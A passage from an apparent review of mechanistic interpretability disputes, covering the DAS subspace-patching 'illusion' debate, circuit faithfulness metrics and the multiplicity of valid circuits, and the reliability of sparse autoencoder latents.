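For the MLP, the disconnected part of v is the part in the nullspace of the layer's output matrix, the set of directions that the matrix maps to zero. The matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part from the MLP direction, the direction lost more than two thirds of its effect. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there they used the nullspace of the three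 most important later heads instead, and the residual-stream direction lost less than a tenth of its effect. That direction also closely resembled one they had calculated separately from what those heads respond to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions.

Their strongest evidence is a randomised control. They ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, then added the patch's effect on that MLP's output to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the one in the trained MLP. Finding such a direction in the trained MLP therefore reveals little about what its weights do. It shows mainly that the layer lies between two components that communicate.

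Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common. Any MLP on such a path receives the signal, so some direction in it will vary with the signal. The MLP can also write to almost any direction in the residual stream, so some direction in it could influence the later component. DAS only has to add these two directions.

The experiment on factual recall connects this with the earlier argument. Using the larger GPT-2 XL, they trained directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", by patching from a sentence about the Colosseum. The patches often worked in the MLP layers, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the entire layer. They then showed that such a patch and a ROME edit do nearly the same thing. If a layer's activation is x, the two interventions add to its output

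ROME: (b·x)a  patch: (v·x′ − v·x)Wv

In both cases the change is a fixed direction (a or Wv) multiplied by a number that depends on x. Makelov and colleagues looked for the subspace intervention closest to each ROME edit, allowing v to have any length and setting x′ to zero. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention and the edit were very similar on every measure they used. When they removed the disconnected part of v, the score that Hase and colleagues had defined for edits fell below 0.001.

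This would explain why ROME works in layers where tracing does not locate the fact, since the edit can open a path that the model did not previously use. The edit does change the model, as intended, but its success does not show that the layer stored the fact. Other studies that Makelov and colleagues cite support this. They found that editing a fact often fails to change the facts that logically follow from it.

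### The reply

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accepted most of the observations but rejected the word "illusion".

They argued first that the definition also classifies good explanations as illusions. In practice, the test was to remove the disconnected part of a direction, which cannot affect the output, and see whether the effect of patching shrinks. They applied it to the third unit in the toy network, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agreed was the correct direction. Its component in the nullspace of the output weights is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing that leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore count the one genuine direction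 as an illusion.

Their second argument is that such results follow from the nullspace of later weights. Inputs move a layer's activations in certain directions, and nothing keeps these directions separate from the ones that later weights ignore. Whenever the two sets of directions overlap, part of a patch's effect will depend on the disconnected part. This applies to ordinary patching of single neurons too, as the third unit shows. Wu and colleagues agreed that directions like the one in the layer-8 MLP will be common, but regarded them as facts about how networks represent things. They pointed out that the toy network can be seen as computing x − x + x. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries one copy of the input, (1, −1, 0)/√2 cancels it, and the third unit supplies another. Patching along the first direction replaces one copy, which gives x′ − x + x = x′.

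The rest of the reply attributes the cases in GPT-2 to choices in training and evaluation. Patching the MLP direction made the model give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, whereas the unpatched model gives the right name 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues regularly saw success rates of around 85% in their own study of another language model, so they read 4% as a failure to find anything. They also objected to measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name a patch removes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about 50% of its preference but behaves the same. Some plots showed that the disconnected part varied more with name position than the rest did, but they argued that this could not support a causal claim, just as a successful probe could not.

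For factual recall, they objected that the researchers trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction trained this way only has to produce one particular answer, so it would be surprising if DAS failed to find such a direction.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the name experiment with DAS and got nearly the same results, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position and that attention in layer 8 adds most of that information. The two groups therefore agreed about how the model does the task.

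The objection to the factual-recall experiment is a good one. Without new facts to test on, the experiment shows that a flexible search can force an answer, but not that a careful user of DAS would be fooled. The objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names and a new template. The 0.505 example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2 strongly preferred the right name to begin with. That name was typically about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and losing 46.7% of that preference would reduce the ratio to about 6 or 7.

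Requiring a patch to change the model's answer would have ruled out the MLP direction, but it would also rule out components that matter. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each layer-8 attention head separately, every head scored 0%, including the two that earlier research and their own tests had identified as the most important. When a signal is spread over several heads, patching any one of them often won't change the answer. The reply also doesn't discuss the MLP with random weights, which is the hardest result to reconcile with calling these directions discoveries about the network.

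### Both sides on the toy network

The toy network is small enough to check both positions by hand. The table shows the results of patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along the third unit and along the supposedly illusory direction. The last two rows use only what remains of that direction after removing its nullspace component, first without rescaling and then rescaled to length 1.

| | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
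|---|---|---|
| Hidden units after the patch | (1, 0, 5) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Output using the remainder | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Output using the rescaled remainder | 5 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the good direction keeps 20% of its effect and the bad one keeps 40%, so the test penalizes the good direction more. This result supports Wu and colleagues. They also noted that the original code rescales the remainder, and they expected this to make the false alarm worse. Rescaling instead removes the false alarm, because the good direction then keeps its full effect. But the bad direction does too, so the test fails to detect the illusion that the example was meant to illustrate.

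The test fails on the toy network because that network has a single output. Removing the nullspace leaves only one direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, so both candidates turn into it. This direction is not dormant, because it includes some of the third unit. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so many directions can remain, and there the MLP direction did lose most of its effect. The test can therefore be informative in a large network, but its result should not be treated as a definition of an illusion.

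Checking whether a patch creates abnormal activations does not distinguish the good direction from the bad one either. Normal inputs always give hidden units of the form (x, 0, x). The patch along the bad direction produces (3, 2, 1) and the patch along the good one produces (1, 0, 5), and no input could produce either. Each unit in (1, 0, 5) has a value it could normally have, whereas the second unit in (3, 2, 1) is no longer zero. That difference matters only if the three units are the right parts to consider.

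Makelov and colleagues admit this in an appendix, where they describe the same network in rotated coordinates. There, (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the whole signal and the other two directions are disconnected and dormant. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so the case for the word "illusion" depends on evidence from outside the example: attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs in real transformers, most MLP layers take no part in a given task, and pairs of strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. These grounds are reasonable, but they are assumptions about how networks are organised, and patching alone cannot confirm them.

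### Geiger on both sides

Geiger, whose method was the main target of the criticism, co-wrote the reply to it. Geiger is also an author of the version of the criticism published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 preprint had already thanked Geiger for helping to write parts of it and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative", and the reply thanked Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft.

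The conference version is much shorter but keeps the title, the word "illusion", the results for the name task and the recommendations. Some of the changes bring it closer to the reply. Its abstract attributes the illusion to "naïve approaches" to patching subspaces, and its introduction adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The main text also states that the factual-recall experiment used 40 pairs of facts.

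The conference version also moves the toy network to an appendix and changes its output weight from 2 to −2, which makes the misleading direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. Its main text no longer includes the long discussion of why the effect deserves to be called an illusion, or the possibility that real signals cancel out. On fact editing, the preprint argued both from ROME edits to patches and from patches to edits, but the main text of the conference version keeps only the second argument. These changes should not all be read as concessions, since the conference had a page limit and Geiger had been involved earlier. Even so, the conference version is narrower and has more about how the effect arises.

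### Verdict on subspaces: narrowed, November 2023 to January 2024

By January 2024, both sides accepted that patching can find a direction that controls the output in the expected way, but cannot show by itself that the network relies on that direction, because others may work equally well. At first, such a direction had seemed to be the one the network uses. Wu and colleagues wrote that a complex network is likely to have several correct descriptions, and Makelov and colleagues asked for evidence beyond the effect on the output. The two groups reached this agreement in only two months, helped by reading each other's drafts, but they never agreed on whether to call the extra directions illusions. A later result on causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, extends the problem to entire random networks and belongs with the dispute over circuits.

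The two groups give compatible practical advice. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching at bottlenecks, above all the residual stream, because no earlier component's signal can bypass the patch there. They also recommend identifying which components write to and read from a direction. Wu and colleagues insist on training with many examples and testing on new ones.

The control with random weights deserves wider use than either side gave it. Many studies compare a direction with random directions, as Tigges and colleagues did. That works if the direction was chosen without looking at the effect of patching it. But DAS selects a direction for that effect, so its direction will almost always beat a random one, even in a layer that contributes nothing. A fairer comparison runs the same search on a layer with random weights, just as Hewitt and Liang trained the same probe on random labels.

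## Circuits: when several explanations fit equally well

A claim about a circuit is broader than one about a patched fact or direction, because it covers a whole set of components. Researchers first disputed whether circuits' faithfulness scores can be trusted, and then whether a network contains a single correct circuit.

### How to find and score a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example, using the name task on which Makelov and colleagues later tested DAS. A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that seem to follow this algorithm. Some detect the repeated name, others pass that information to the end of the sentence, and "name mover" heads there attend to the remaining name and copy it.

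They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they patched in its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to the output, and kept the heads for which this changed the output most. Then they used the same method to look for the heads that influence those.

To score the circuit, they ablated every other head, replacing its activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but preserves the fact that a name should come next. The faithfulness score is

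100 × (circuit's preference for the right name) / (whole model's preference)

where the preference is again the difference between the two names' scores. The whole model's preference averaged 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, which gives 87%.

A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough, each scores 100% alone. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original preference. A simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head came within 0.1 of the model's preference, closer than the full circuit, although random removals exposed its gaps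 more easily. The paper that made circuits popular in language models already contained evidence that faithfulness alone is not enough to identify the right circuit.

### Components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contributed little to it had compensated. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, since a network trained with parts randomly switched off might learn backups for them.

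McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled out dropout as the general cause by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how much every later layer then contributed to the model's top answer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which usually lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer there adds 10 points to the answer's score, ablating it lowers the score by only about 3.

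This leaves open whether a circuit should include the backup components, which the intact model hardly uses but which preserve the behaviour when someone tries to remove it.

### Scores that depend on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the name circuit while varying details of the method. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of with an average, lowered the score. So did ablating heads at every token, even though the circuit specifies particular tokens. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median score well above 100%, although this version best matched the original hypothesis. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

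The score also depended on whether the averaging was done before or after the division. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences first, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real sentences, too, the second method gave much higher scores, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but often not on a given sentence.

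Miller and colleagues argued that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They used a Tracr model, whose mechanism is known, that computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes the positions, so it looks essential. Three automatic search methods had seemed to recover this circuit imperfectly because the reference circuit assumed zeroing while the searches used swaps. When both used the same ablation and all three methods searched over connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the ablation is stated, but some of the disagreement between scores arises because they measure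 different things.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the single score with formal tests. In the strict versions, the circuit and the model must outperform each other about equally often (equivalence), the rest of the model must retain no information about how well the model does the task (independence), and the circuit must contain no unnecessary connections (minimality). They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

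| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Choosing the right name | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed all of these tests come from GPT-2 Small, while the others come from toy models. About 20% of the connections in the name circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit could be removed without reducing faithfulness. Still, equivalence is a strict test, since a circuit that did 1% worse than the model on every sentence would fail it. In a looser test, both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. This suggests that they capture part of how the model does these tasks, though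 they include unnecessary parts and leave out some that matter.

### Counting every explanation

These problems might have been signs of imperfect search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, removed that possibility by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, for instance

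(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both are always right, but they have different intermediate steps, so a mechanistic explanation should say which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms instead, and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

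The second search relies on causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. Researchers usually test this by swapping in the variable's value from another input. They report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. All 159 matches scored 100%.

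As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

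The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection are counted as separate. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove many near-duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation either. Two different algorithms also passed a causal test perfectly in the same network, which is harder to dismiss than the totals.

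### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how far this can go. To test an algorithm, a researcher has to say where in an activation each variable lives. An alignment map φ does this by converting the activation h into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. Swapping the variable's value from input A into input B gives

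h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_B), φ(h_A)))

where "swap" takes the variable's coordinates from A and the rest from B. In DAS, φ is a rotation, so each variable occupies a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
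- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce. It assumes that the network loses no information about its input, so each activation identifies the input that produced it. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's output after a swap and select an activation that makes the network produce the same output. Sutter and colleagues described this as a form of extreme overfitting. The assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

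Untrained networks fall outside the theorem because they do not solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally, using the name task and language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training.

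Linear maps worked better as a test. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. With linear maps, the intermediate results also appeared easier to manipulate in the early layers of a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, a difference that vanished with non-linear maps. Restricting φ to linear maps therefore makes it possible for an algorithm to fail, but this assumes that the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and there is good evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

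This is the old argument about probe size in a new setting. Pimentel, who took part in that argument in 2020, supervised the new work.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledged that toy networks might be unusual. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still very different from a language model.

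*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same elsewhere. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of connections that some circuits with little overlap must produce nearly the same output. Just 30 connections have more than a billion subsets. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences in output don't change that answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

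Multiplicity is a bigger problem in some cases than in others, however. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons like those researchers present as explanations and tested every subset of each group, using language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Circuits also vary with the examples used to find them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found this on GPT-2 Small even when it computed each component's effect exactly, so approximations in the search are not the only cause. However, it counted all connections equally and acknowledged that the circuits might still share a stable core. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks guarantees that small changes to the examples will not change the circuit.

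### Four replies

One reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones, but linear maps can mislead too, as DAS did on the random MLP. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features to produce an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a more expressive map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends expressive maps where simple ones fail, provided the tasks are challenging, because a variable that a linear map misses may be stored non-linearly.

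Testing on new inputs catches some false matches. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their learned map failed. But in their main experiments the maps worked on held-out examples, so whether the test catches a false match depends heavily on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

Richer interventions can rule out explanations that fit a network's ordinary behaviour. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studied networks that read handwritten digits, with 64 candidate explanations. Accuracy on ordinary images could not show which one a network followed, and the intended explanation mispredicted 52% of the interventions in one set of tests. Interventions eliminated candidates until those remaining made the same predictions for every intervention under study. Those predictions are guaranteed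 to be right if the true explanation was among the 64, but nobody can write such a list for a language model with much confidence.

The last reply is to stop looking for a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares circuits using more abstract descriptions that several circuits can share. This is reasonable if the explanations agree about everything the researcher wants to predict or change, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because disabling one circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour may leave another intact.

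### Verdict: open since July 2023

The dispute has lasted almost three and a half years, counting from McGrath and colleagues. Both sides accept that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation and that several circuits can pass the same test, but they still disagree about what a circuit shows in that case. Someone who thinks a network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others, whereas someone who only wants to predict and control the network can accept several. Méloux and colleagues set out both positions without choosing between them, and papers from 2026 are still divided between narrowing the set of circuits that pass and accepting that there are several.

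The work has changed how researchers test circuits more than how often they look for them. Barez and colleagues describe growing interest in the circuit framework, but a careful study now has to say which ablation it used, compare its circuit with random ones, and check whether different examples give a different answer. Readers could not learn any of this from the 87% figure of 2022.

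## Do sparse autoencoder latents reflect what the model learned?

Circuits are hard to describe clearly in terms of attention heads and neurons, which often do several unrelated jobs. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore used latents instead, which are labelled directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find in a network's activations. Critics argue that many latents reflect the input text or the SAE's random starting point rather than what the model learned, and that the usual scores would not reveal this.

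### A neuron that changed its meaning

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for a shared theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT using several text datasets. A neuron's top sentences might share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. The same happened with directions that combined many neurons.

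They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the texts, since each collection covers only a narrow range of English. For instance, a neuron that responds to both song titles and the dates of battles would look like a music neuron on album reviews and a history neuron on military biographies. A researcher who studied only one collection would find a convincing explanation and see no sign that anything was wrong.

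### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network fits in more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. An activation is then

h = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Two neurons can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

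f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is active, h is (1, 0), and its weighted sums with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves exactly feature 1. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. The arrangement works well only if few features are active at once. It also makes the first neuron respond to all three features.

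An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, with one entry per latent, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. There are often 16 to 64 times as many latents as neurons. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

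The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Several newer types control sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep only the k most active latents for each token, BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold that a latent must exceed. Matryoshka SAEs also require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves. Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation.

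The loss doesn't measure how the network uses h. Minimizing the loss also doesn't always separate distinct features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions.

### Labels and scores from a language model

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents or more, so researchers have language models label them. Typically, one model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of it. A second model reads the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts whether each passage does. The latent's interpretability score is the second model's accuracy, and random guessing would score 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in each passage are highlighted, and the second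 model predicts whether those words activated the latent.

A high score means that the label predicts when the latent is active, but not that the network learned the concept in training or uses it.

### The positive case

Two 2023 papers made sparse autoencoders popular in interpretability research: *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal language. They also used a randomised transformer as a control. According to a later paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, the interpretability scores clearly distinguished the two transformers.

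In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed that latent at a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent's direction can control the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, as in the dispute over patching.

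### Latents in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (January 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the 2018 test for saliency maps to SAEs on larger models. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream of several versions of each. One version was the trained model, and another had its original weights from before training. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the word vectors. As a further control, they replaced the trained model's word vectors with fresh noise at every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

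Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. The noise control scored close to chance. The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to this control, and for the largest model the trained and random scores overlapped. For the smallest model the trained version scored higher, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result on a one-layer model. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar for trained and random models. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much data for two of the models, which made no qualitative difference.

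The examples suggest why. One latent from layer 20 of a fully random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A random network gives each word its own pattern of numbers, and an SAE can find that pattern again, much as probes recognised words in untrained networks. Superposition in the input can also survive random weights. If h = Dz for some directions D and sparse strengths z, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

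Wh = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their input look sparser than it was, but did not determine which effect matters more.

The trained and random models did differ in how widely a latent's activity was spread over different words, which the scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent active on only one word and 2 bits for one whose activity is divided equally among four. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. High-entropy latents in random models also tended to have poor labels. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different words and still matched their labels. These are the best candidates for concepts that the model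 learned, though Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary.

Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They published it as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, narrowing the claim to the metrics and denying that their results show SAEs fail to find learned features in real models. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because a method can find words in a random network and concepts in a trained one. They also cite an earlier study of networks trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

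Other SAE researchers seem to have accepted the findings as valid but attributed them partly to the scoring procedure. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarised replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others this way. The commenter was not very surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model.

### Different seeds, different latents

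If SAEs found the features a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In the same month, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

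Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of a small Pythia model, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of latents with a counterpart in another SAE rose only slowly as more SAEs were trained. About 35% of the latents in one Pythia SAE had no counterpart in any of eight others.

Many of the unshared latents were poor, with labels such as "punctuation marks" that predicted little, but some were clear and specific. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, yet the latent paired with it in the other SAE was almost unrelated. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another would find, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to list everything a model represents and check it for anything dangerous.

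The instability depends on the type and size of the SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with the original sparsity penalty, found that over 90% of latents were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose also found that this penalty was more stable than TopK, that longer training increased the overlap, and that adding latents reduced it. Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether latents are reproducible. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged before SAEs with different seeds learn similar latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

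Even a latent that appears with every seed may not match its label. Suppose that one latent represents words beginning with L and another represents "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but often only the second is. This failure is called feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose the penalty is λ times the total strength of the active latents, f_L and f_lion are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation is f_L + f_lion. Two separate latents reconstruct it with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along (f_L + f_lion)/√2 reconstructs it equally well with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The latent for L is then inactive on "lion" but still active on "lemon", so a researcher who looked only at its strongest examples would miss the failure. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences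 between seeds, because longer training should increase absorption but made their SAEs more alike.

### Known features that SAEs miss

Researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right sparsity.

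When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of them. The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right directions.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the recovered features were almost entirely the most common ones. Feature frequencies ranged from about 6 in 100 samples to 3 in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 7% to 9% of features therefore account for 50% to 59% of all feature activity,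 and the most common 43% for almost 99%. Missing most of the rare features is still a serious gap for safety research, since a dangerous behaviour may well depend on a feature that is rarely active.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together, and some depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". The best type of SAE, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting when its features were active, while ordinary supervised probes averaged 0.974. Since every feature in this test is a direction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the design and training of SAEs, not the underlying hypothesis. They see the result as a reason to build better SAEs.

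It is less clear which type is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. With 100 latents active, its average similarity to the true features was 0.375, against 0.825 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK, and the two groups used different measures of recovery and different sparsity levels, so their rankings can't be compared directly. Ideally, though, a benchmark whose true features are all known would show clearly which type is best.

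### Frozen baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, where they randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. They trained three baselines alongside the ordinary SAEs. In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random and only the encoder learns. In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide which inputs activate each latent stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

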